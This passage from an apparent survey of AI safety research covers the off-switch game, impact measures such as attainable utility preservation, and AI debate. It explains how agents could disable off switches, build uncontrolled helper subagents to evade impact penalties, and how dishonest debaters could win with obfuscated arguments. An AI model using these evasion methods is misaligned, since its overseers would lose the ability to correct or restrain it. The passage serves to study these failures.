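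None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about $\theta$. Carey objected that an off switch shouldn't depend on this assumption, since people want one in case something else in the system goes wrong. He suggested a small shutdown module that engineers could verify on its own, attached to a robot with no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. Every patch in the table except hard-coding is meant to supply such an incentive, but none does so reliably, though Carey thought it feasible to describe a system that would.

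### Fully updated deference

The other well-known objection, also from MIRI and from around the same time, is that a robot defers only while the human can still teach it something. In the ±10 example with a human who errs a tenth of the time, deferring is worth 5. Suppose the robot could instead disable its switch and learn $U$ another way, perhaps by reading her letters, which would reduce its payoff by 0.1. That plan is worth 5.9, so the robot disables the switch now because it expects to learn $U$ later.

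Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded this. In the example it doesn't harm the human's interests, because the robot learns $U$ and acts only when the action is good for her. The critics added a claim about where the learning ends up, which Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People can get the AI to listen by saying they know the colour, but once they tell it, it has no further use for them.

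Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, replied in the same post that the example has little to do with off switches. He argued that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility, and that they should use a broad prior instead. He added that if the AI's final estimate of human utility were 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what was possible, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

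Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answered that the AI doesn't have to become certain before it stops asking. It stops once further evidence isn't worth gathering, and it can foresee that point from the start. He expected any learning rule that people now know how to write to end up far from human values. With a perfect rule, people would never need to stop the AI, but it still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

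According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. Carey's game is relevant because its faulty robot loses 50 points, though its code differs from a working robot's by only one character, a sign error. So a small error in the specification isn't necessarily small in utility, which is how Russell measured errors. But this one example doesn't establish Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that every available rule would end badly. He gave no proof, and it isn't clear what a proof would look like.

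### Later changes to the game

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, altered three other assumptions. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that proposes one action and hears "shut off" should stay on and propose another, since 99 rounds remain. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", restores obedience. If she sometimes judges long plans wrongly, or if asking her has a downside, the robot will sometimes go ahead without her. In the scheme's favour, the post adds that these disobedient robots mostly pause or ask about something else, and are unlikely to carry out the plan she has just rejected. A commenter replied that human irrationality does little harm if the robot knows exactly how the human is irrational, and that serious problems arise when its model of her is wrong.

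According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues changed what each player knows and showed that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi adapts their version of the game and gives a small set of utilities that guarantees corrigibility in it. The original game was attractive because the agent deferred out of uncertainty about human preferences, but Nayebi's method doesn't depend on that uncertainty.

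*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) shows a limit on what even a flawless observer can learn. It considers two possible goals, where every action that is best for the true goal is also among the best for the other. Suppose the true goal has one best action, the other has two, and the robot starts out considering the goals equally likely. If a perfectly rational human picks at random among her best actions, seeing her take the true goal's best action raises the robot's confidence in that goal only to two thirds.

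Practical work has also advanced. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including three of the original four authors, showed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) how to solve the games with exponentially less computation and without requiring the human to be rational. *The Oversight Game* also reports a system called AssistanceZero that helps a Minecraft player who could have any of more than $10^{400}$ goals. Carey kept working on shutdown and proved in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) that an AI system won't harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

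### Why nine months was enough

Carey's counterexample is a short expected-value calculation that a competent reader could have done at once, so the delay depended on attention, and it was short because the right people were paying it. Hadfield-Menell had presented the theorems at a colloquium held in MIRI's offices between 27 May and 17 June 2016, months before the paper came out. MIRI had helped write the 2015 list of requirements for corrigibility, and it funded Carey's work. At least eight people are known to have been looking at the proposal, counting its authors, Milli, Carey and the two people Carey thanked for comments.

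The form of the off-switch game helped critics. It has three moves, one unknown number and explicit assumptions, so a critic can change an assumption and recompute the answer. Carey did this, and in the same month *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rebuilt the game with chance choosing the human's utility at the start. By 1 November, Ngo was covering the original paper and Carey's reply in a Cambridge seminar, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility* (2017).

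Exactness can't be the whole explanation, because Armstrong's formula was also exact and its flaws took far longer to find. Carey had the 2015 list of requirements, which Armstrong's first readers lacked, and he showed a value-learning robot failing four of them. The Berkeley group had also told its critics where to look for flaws. Fully updated deference has been much harder to settle because it depends on which priors people will be able to write down for systems far more capable than any they have built, and the three-move game doesn't model that.

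## Impact measures and the subagent problem (2018–2020)

Utility indifference and the off-switch game both depend on someone pressing a switch in time. An impact measure is meant to limit the damage even if nobody does. It penalizes an agent for large or unneeded effects on the world, and designers can compute the penalty without a full account of human values. If it worked, an agent with a badly chosen goal would cause only minor harm.

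In September 2018 Alex Turner published an impact measure that he thought met every requirement he had listed. Within days Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could get around it by building a second agent, but he didn't publish a clear worked example until early 2020, about 17 months after the proposal.

### A robot and a vase

*Worrying about the Vase*, which Turner posted under the forum name TurnTrout, opens with the usual example, from Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot gets a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but then they would need one for lamps, another for scratched floors, and so on.

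A ban on irreversible changes is too strict, because a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) therefore subtracts a penalty for such changes from the reward. Walking round the vase takes the robot only a little longer, so even a modest penalty is enough to keep it from breaking the vase. The robot still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

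In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already looked for a general definition of low impact that would stop a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. They compared the world with one in which nobody had ever turned the AI on. In *Appendix*, a 2020 post on how a subagent could get powerful, Armstrong wrote that his early measures worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to get anything useful out of the AI.

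### Relative reachability

An impact penalty needs a baseline state of the world and a way to measure how far the agent has moved the world from it. Krakovna and colleagues treated these as separate choices and showed that the obvious baselines give an agent bad incentives.

Suppose the baseline is the robot's starting state, and the robot is in a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty when the customer eats it.

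An *inaction baseline* fixes this by comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi either way, so the robot leaves it alone. But this baseline causes a different problem when the robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it off the end. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

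A *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner, compares the robot's last action with doing nothing on that step. The robot is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. This comparison misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking several turns after the robot puts it on a conveyor belt, so it also has to include "inaction rollouts", projections of what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on.

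The simplest measure of distance is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. Once it has broken one vase it can't, so it can break another ninety-nine at no extra cost. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over every possible state:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline, $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x;y)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. Two vases have four possible arrangements of broken and intact, all reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one reachable, for a penalty of 0.75.

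Krakovna and colleagues introduced this measure in the first version of their paper, in June 2018. In a later version, they compared it with Turner's and found that both measures, when paired with the stepwise baseline, avoided all these bad incentives in small gridworlds (test worlds made of squares).

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner had been stuck on a dilemma. An agent that is penalized for every change in the world has a reason to stop other people from changing things, but if the penalty leaves out changes that other people make, the agent has a reason to get them to make the changes it would be penalized for making itself.

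His solution, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, was to measure what the agent could achieve instead of its effects on the world. On this view, an action has a high impact if it increases or decreases the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals. He called the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. He told Filan in 2021 that he wanted an agent to keep its ability to do many different things, so that it could do well at the true human goal without knowing what that goal was.

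The designer chooses some *auxiliary rewards*, goals that the agent will be scored on but won't pursue. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how much of it the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its best to maximise $R_i$. Write $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

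and the agent maximises its main reward minus some multiple of the penalty. This is the simpler form that Turner and two co-authors published in February 2019. The 2018 version covered all computable utility functions and scaled the penalty by the impact of making a single paperclip, so that people could start with a tiny budget and raise it slowly.

Suppose the robot with the box has three auxiliary rewards, for an upright vase, clean windows and a full battery. The numbers below are invented, and the penalty has a weight of 1.

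| Action | Main reward | Vase | Windows | Battery | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Go straight through the vase | 10 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Go round the vase | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Take the building's master key and cut through the offices | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Under AUP, the robot goes around the vase and leaves the key. It would take the key if there were no penalty, or if the penalty counted only losses, as relative reachability does, because the key makes every goal easier. AUP also penalizes gains, which was supposed to keep the agent from accumulating power.

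The same penalty discourages tampering with an off switch. If the agent expects someone to shut it down, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch raises every $Q_i$ and is heavily penalized. Turner proved that an agent with a small enough impact budget would leave the switch alone.

One of his requirements was that a measure should penalise an agent for creating high-impact successors. He took one sentence to declare the requirement met, on the grounds that creating such a successor is "basically just as impactful as being that successor agent".

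### Early objections

Turner's own post listed several ways to game the penalty and said there were probably more. In one, the agent builds a device that controls what it observes, so that every auxiliary goal stays as attainable as before while the agent pursues its main goal freely. His defence was *intent verification*, a prohibitive penalty on any action that doesn't make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would.

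One early commenter doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a penalty high enough to forbid every action would meet nearly all of Turner's requirements. The commenter thought it was hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do some work. Another worried that a penalty for gaining ability doesn't distinguish an off switch from an ordinary obstacle that the agent ought to remove.

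On 25 September 2018, Armstrong described an agent whose first act is to create a subagent. The subagent pursues the main goal across the world but makes sure the original agent observes exactly what it would have observed if it had done nothing. Turner had defined the auxiliary goals over the agent's own actions and observations, so this very disruptive act gets about the same penalty as an act with no effect.

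Turner replied that this was the observation trick he had already listed, which Daniel Demski had suggested to him that summer. He said intent verification blocked it. Armstrong thought intent verification would also forbid harmless restraint. In his example, an agent orders one paperclip from a machine, which asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. A low-impact agent should answer that yes, it is sure, but that is a bad move for an agent that wants paperclips. Turner conceded that it was an open question how strict the test could be.

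Other critics doubted the whole approach. In an April 2019 thread, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one respondent wanted to divide alignment into parts that could be solved separately. The respondent thought an impact measure would probably help implement a finished solution, but it didn't look like one of those parts.

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, online by March 2019, Armstrong argued that a low-impact agent needs some information about what people want, though much less than a full account. It has to know that smashed vases matter and changes in convection currents don't.

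Armstrong's example of 26 August 2019 was a robot that can kick a bucket of water into a pool. Usually nobody would mind, but the water might have sentimental value to someone, and then the loss is permanent, even though the physical event is nearly the same. Turner replied that the robot would simply walk round the bucket, and that what matters is whether the robot takes power away from people. Armstrong answered that sometimes the robot must kick the bucket, and only human preferences distinguish those cases. By May 2021 Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the reachability paper, had come to a similar view. She told Filan that a useful measure that ignores human values is "probably not possible", and credited the point to Rohin Shah.

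Turner could accept most of this and keep his main claim. A robot that spills the wrong bucket is a nuisance, and a designer can address this by choosing better auxiliary rewards. The subagent problem is more serious because it threatens the limit on power.

### The helper and the red button

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, published on 24 February 2020, Armstrong put an agent in a gridworld where it gets its main reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for the first time any robot steps on a red button eight squares from where the agent starts.

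The best way to earn the auxiliary reward is to walk straight to the red button, so the reward is worth less the farther the agent is from the button. If each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 (a figure chosen for illustration), the auxiliary reward is worth $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ at the start and 0.9 from the square next to the button. Suppose the penalty uses the inaction baseline and counts only increases in this value. The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one, where the penalty would be $0.90 - 0.43 = 0.47$. If the penalty is weighted heavily enough, the agent takes a long winding corridor instead, as its designers intended.

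Three robot parts lie beside the agent. It assembles them into a helper, which goes down the short corridor and presses the blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the agent itself could earn the auxiliary reward. The agent is still eight squares away, so the value stays at 0.43 and the penalty at zero.

This works only if the agent can't give the helper orders. If the agent could shout "go south!" when the helper was next to the red button, it would be one move from the auxiliary reward, and the value would jump to 0.9. The penalty therefore favours a helper that the agent can't control. In a variant of the world where every route the agent could walk itself incurs some penalty, building the helper can be the way to get the blue button pressed with the lowest penalty.

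The agent also has to build the helper without being penalised for it. Armstrong's solution was a program with two branches. If the agent starts to maximise the auxiliary reward, the helper assists or obstructs it just enough to keep the expected reward where it would have been without a helper. If the agent does anything else, the program doesn't restrict what the helper does.

The calculation of $Q_i$ assumes that the agent will go on to maximise $R_i$, so it covers only the first branch. The agent knows that it will really take the second, because the red button isn't its goal. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing for ever. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is zero by definition, so the agent incurs no penalty for what the helper does. The agent should finalise the program early and attach the legs last, because a nearly finished robot that the agent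 could still reprogram might count as extra power.

In the earlier *Appendix* post, the danger was a row of glowing squares that let any robot on them teleport. The penalty kept the agent two moves away from the squares, but its helper walked onto one.

Armstrong also showed that the trick works without a helper. An agent that disables its own ability to turn while walking can go straight past the red button, since it couldn't step onto the button even if it tried. The measure was meant to stop the agent from having the power to do certain things, but if the agent can restrict its own future choices, the measure becomes a much weaker rule against doing them.

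### Which versions survive

How much a helper can get away with depends on the baseline and on whether the measure penalises gains or losses.

| Penalty | What a helper can do |
|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Act freely after the first turn or two |
| Inaction baseline, charge for gains | Go near the red button but not press it |
| Inaction baseline, charge for losses | Act only as an extension of the agent, under its orders |
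| Inaction baseline, charge for both | Act within both sets of limits |

A penalty for gains keeps the helper from pressing the red button, because the agent could then earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The value would climb from 0.43 towards 1 as the helper approached the button. Under a penalty for losses, if the agent has the only pair of legs and gives them to an independent helper, it is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button and the value drops to zero. A penalty for both is harder to evade, but Armstrong thought an agent could do it, much as a person can carry very little cash but keep a bank card.

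He judged that these results undermine the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, which tries to keep an agent *able* to reach many states. But relative reachability was never designed to penalize gains in power, and that penalty is what made AUP attractive.

The most obvious weakness in the argument is that building the helper may be hard. In the gridworld, the parts are nearby and there is only one auxiliary reward. A real helper would use up resources, and its program would have to balance many rewards. Armstrong had no proof that an agent could always do this. He argued that a capable agent would have far more options than his toy examples required, and that the penalty only has to be lower than the penalty for doing the job directly, not zero. That seems plausible for very capable agents, which people would most need to restrain. Weaker agents may be unable to do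 it, so AUP could still be useful for them.

Intent verification might not catch the helper either, since each step of building it plausibly brings the main goal closer. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the formula fails because it doesn't distinguish a helper from a human, and that a robust measure would need a more complex account of who is responsible for what. Turner called responsibility a red herring and said simple measures already worked in complex environments.

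He took the counterexample itself seriously. In a comment on *Appendix*, he wrote that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. At the time, he was exploring a version of AUP that penalises the agent for becoming more able to achieve its *own* goal. At the end of February 2020, after about 700 hours of work on a series of essays, he gave a 25% chance that a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists, and a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for agents below human level on a very wide range of real tasks.

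Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP produced cautious behaviour in gridworlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He has since argued against an assumption behind his early work on side effects, that a reward gives a trained system a goal to pursue. He now thinks reward is closer to a setting that controls how strongly each piece of training data changes the system. If he's right, training with an AUP penalty may not produce the agent described in either the proposal or the counterexample.

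### What each objection needed

| Date | Objection | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | A safe, value-free measure may leave the agent useless | Turner's list of requirements |
| 25 September 2018 | A subagent can control what the agent observes | Turner's 2018 formula |
| By March 2019 | Low impact needs some information about preferences | Everyday examples |
| April 2019 | Impact can't be separated from the rest of alignment | A general view of the problem |
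| 26 August 2019 | The worth of a bucket of water depends on people | An everyday example |
| By 12 February 2020 | A helper can gain power unpenalised | The penalty formula and a gridworld |
| 24 February 2020 | Some baselines and penalties fail worse than others | Results on baselines from 2018–2019 |

Most of these objections required only careful reading. Anyone could have thought of the bucket in 2015, when Armstrong and Levinstein were already writing about low impact. The comparison in the last row, however, builds on work by Krakovna and colleagues, who separated baselines from distance measures and later added inaction rollouts. Armstrong couldn't have tested all the versions it compares in 2018 because some of them didn't exist yet.

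The basic trick was described before that work. Turner had raised the dilemma of agents that get others to do their dirty work before AUP, and his requirement about successors shows that he knew what to check. In the comments on *Appendix*, a commenter said they had made the same point earlier in a comment on Turner's 2018 post, and Armstrong agreed. The earlier comment already contained the essential program, in which the helper gives the agent as much of any other reward as the agent could have obtained alone.

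AUP also had plenty of readers. At least fourteen named people had worked on it, given feedback on it or compared it with another measure: Turner, the seven people he thanked for feedback or test environments, Krakovna and her four co-authors, and Armstrong.

But many of them found the proposal hard to follow. One commenter told Turner that nobody in the discussion, the commenter included, seemed to have grasped his conception of AUP, and Turner later said he had spent much of a year thinking about his mistakes in explaining it. Readers didn't understand Armstrong's first posts on subagents either, so he rewrote them with examples and many pictures. In the model of thin attention, unclear writing lowers $p$, each reader's chance of spotting the flaw, so clearer writing would have raised $p$ without adding readers.

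## Debate and the obfuscated arguments problem (2018–2020)

Critics of Turner's impact measure could work directly from his formula. Debate also came with a theorem, but its central claim was about what happens when people judge an argument, which nobody could settle by theory alone. OpenAI researchers began testing it with human players in the second half of 2019, more than a year after the proposal. They kept finding ways for a dishonest player to win and fixed most of them. The one they couldn't fix was the obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate.

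### The game

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards the winner over many games, so the systems should learn to give answers they can defend. After training, developers can skip the debate and just take the answer.

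In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not a full list of the points for and against each place. She trusts it because either side would have raised a better objection if it had one.

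Lying is supposed to be harder than refuting a lie because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to expose one.

### What the theorem says

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time*, the usual standard for a feasible computation, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$ and asked which problems $H$ could settle with different kinds of help.

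Without help, $H$ can settle only the problems that it can solve itself. If one AI system supplies evidence for $H$ to check, it can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. With two systems arguing against each other, it can settle any problem in PSPACE. This much larger class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The answer to a question $q$ is yes if

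$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, the first debater can choose an opening statement $x_0$ and then answer whatever the opponent says so that $H$ finally decides in the first debater's favour.

A short debate can settle a long computation, such as counting primes. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, with 97 up to 512 and 75 above it. Suppose a debater claims there are 173. It has to say how many are in each half, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the first debater divides that half again, and after ten divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. Each extra division doubles the range, so a debate with 100 divisions covers about $10^{30}$ numbers.

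For this to work, the opponent has to know which half is wrong every time. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can just count. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and didn't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. A real debater might know that the total is wrong but have only rough estimates for the two halves, and would then have to guess which one to attack.

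### Early tests

The 2018 paper also reported a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a trained image classifier, received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. Irving and colleagues then had two programs take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argued for the true digit, and the other argued for a false digit it had to name in advance. The judge picked the true digit over the false one for 88.9% of the images.

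They also built a website where two people argued to a judge about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal games, they found it extremely difficult to lie. They left formal experiments with people to future work.

Both games gave the debaters more information than the judge, as a stand-in for better reasoning. This was a sensible start, but it couldn't have revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, because an honest player who can see the whole image knows which statements about it are false.

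### Debates about physics

The later experiments used questions that require reasoning. The main researchers in 2019 were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, and they took most of their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question is about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

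Two debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who didn't, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Workers recruited online often judged carelessly, so the team later introduced a screening test that required them to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

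In the first debates, players wrote whatever they liked. The debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team then repeatedly ran debates until one failed, identified the problem and changed the rules to deal with it.

| Problem | What the dishonest debater did | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Ignored questions or pretended not to understand them | Rounds that narrow the debate to one disputed claim |
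| Ambiguity | Changed the meaning of a phrase to suit whichever claim was under attack | Cross-examination |
| Misleading implications | Made claims that were each true but together suggested a false answer | An extra question in each round about which answer the claims support |
| Looping | Kept steering the debate back to the same question | A small charge for choosing what to discuss next |
| Overconfidence | Claimed to be 99.99% sure when 98% was right, and so won 98% of the time | A score for accurate probabilities instead of a simple win or loss |

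Under the rules of early 2020, each debater made an argument of two to four claims in no more than 250 characters and then objected to parts of the other's argument. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The judge's decision about the last round settled the whole debate.

Cross-examination was a response to ambiguous arguments, such as one about an iceberg with air inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air together, whichever was convenient. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it doesn't.

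Developers can save a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which answer would help its side. If it answers consistently, the opponent knows which half of the argument to attack, and if it doesn't, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human player, so the team tried substitutes. In one, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question.

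The penalty for choosing a topic relies on the debaters knowing who is lying. Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and gains ten for a win (invented figures). An honest debater can choose four times to steer the debate towards a real mistake and still gain six points overall. A dishonest debater who keeps choosing won't find a mistake in a sound argument, and so loses points without winning any back.

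### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

All these rules depend on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. Barnes found an exception while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one would squirt farther. As the honest player, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

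In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes invited people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to try to beat trained honest debaters. She also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters. The plan was to start with a few adversaries and, if they found no problem with the debate rules, to recruit more or offer prizes. Four months later, on 23 December, Barnes and Christiano published their account of obfuscated arguments.

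They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The honest debater claims that the number has prime factors smaller than itself. She uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, which doesn't require finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors. If it had any, the smallest would be no larger than its square root, so he picks a number $X$ below the square root and claims first that there is no factor up to $X$, and second that there is none between $X$ and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but she can't tell which. If she could tell every time he divided the range, she would find the factor after about 1,000 divisions, which no one is known to have done. (This is a slightly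 tidied version of the original example.)

He can also copy her reply and say that her proof contains a mistake somewhere, though he can't find it either. Each debater now claims that the other's argument has a flaw in an unknown place, and only one is right.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. A judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, and conclude that if the proof had a mistake, someone would have found it. They were more worried about the physics questions, because they believed that for every one they had studied, they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked no different from honest ones.

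### Why the judge can't tell

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. If the judge checks ten steps at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the false one. She would have to check 500 for an even chance. If she initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, and all ten steps pass, she should still put the chance of a flaw at 49.7%.

A debate that halves the argument ten times is supposed to do much better. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can reach it by choosing the half that contains it each time, but if she has to guess, she will reach it about once in a thousand debates.

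Such arguments are also easy to construct, as Barnes and Christiano showed with an example in formal logic. To defend a false claim $A$, the dishonest debater picks a claim $B$ that is as likely to be true as false. He then argues that $B$ implies $A$, and that if $B$ implies $A$, then $A$ is true. Together these statements establish $A$. In logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since $A$ is false, the first statement is false if $B$ is true, and the second is false if $B$ is false. A debater who doesn't know whether $B$ is true can't tell which statement to attack. Ten rounds of splitting every statement this way, with a new claim each time, produce 1,024 statements, and exactly one is false.

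The version for ordinary language is looser. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, argues that the claim implies its answer, and repeats the process. It doesn't need to know where the flaw is, and is better off not knowing, because the honest debater may be a copy of the same system and would probably know too.

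Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano laid out two for comparison, and already had around 20 to 30 supporting claims after expanding less than half of the tree. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Small doubts add up over that many steps. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 29%.

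A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether her opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had considered something similar. An expert may suspect obfuscation because she has solved many physics problems and noticed which approaches get messy, but she can't easily turn that experience into steps that a layperson could check. Another suggestion was to have both sides write out their whole argument at the start, which works only for arguments short enough to write out.

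This undoes much of the theoretical result. Cross-examination had extended that result from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random checks. They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification, a related scheme of Christiano's in which a system learns to answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. Later protocols, such as the one by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, are meant to recover some of the lost result.

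### Dating the flaw

Irving and colleagues gave the first public warning when they proposed debate in May 2018, cautioning that real systems would only approximate the best play. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that, by December 2020, Irving and others had known of the general problem for years. Their own contribution was to show how often a dishonest debater could create the problem in ordinary language.

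The demonstration therefore dates from December 2020, though it's fairly weak. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the sample arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. A few months later, Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and looked them over, but hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced.

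### Could more people have found it sooner?

Of the 31 months between proposal and demonstration, at least 14 passed before the physics debates began and at most 17 while they were going on. The first period seems to reflect a shortage of people. The experiments needed a physics book, willing players and a web page, all available in 2018. Other researchers could have run them too. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later group hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story the judges couldn't see. The judges did significantly better than with a single adviser.

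Additional groups wouldn't necessarily have encountered the same flaw, though. Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. They switched to physics questions partly because these require the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts.

The second period is harder to attribute because some of the problems partly resulted from earlier fixes. Ambiguity got worse once players had to argue about short claims taken out of context. Misleading implications became harder to answer when the honest debater could pursue only one claim at a time. Looping came from a rule that let a randomly chosen debater decide the next topic.

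Obfuscated arguments can also work in free-form debates, and Barnes and Christiano gave examples. But a dishonest player there has easier tricks, so it's less clear that obfuscation helps. If the team had seen one of these arguments win in the summer of 2019, they would probably have blamed evasion, so in this respect the earlier fixes did have to come first.

Barnes told Filan that she had been stuck on ambiguity until Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested questioning a copy of the debater. The idea already existed, and the team only needed to talk to someone who knew it. With more people from complexity theory involved, some of the fixes might have come weeks sooner.

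Extra players would have helped less. The two write-ups together name 28 people who did the research, took part in debates or offered ideas and comments. In late 2019 the team mostly tested new rules on itself, because the rules still had many failures that were easy to find. Designing rules that fixed one problem without causing another was the slow part. Several teams could have tried different rules at the same time, but each would still have had to design, test and revise its rules repeatedly.

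In May 2018 a reader could also have shown, without experiments, that the theorem doesn't carry over to real debaters, by dropping the assumption of unlimited computing power and writing down the logical recipe for an argument with 1,024 steps and one flaw. This wouldn't have shown that a plain-English argument about icebergs could hide a flaw equally well, and supporters of debate could reasonably have replied that a judge would learn to distrust anything that looked so contrived.

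## Repairing debate (2020–2026)

An honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require her to point to its flaw, and she can't find it. Theorists have published two repairs since Barnes and Christiano described the problem in December 2020. The first, from November 2023, requires debaters to write out their whole argument, so that no step is too hard to check. The second, from June 2025, lets the honest side win without finding the flaw.

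### Writing out the whole argument

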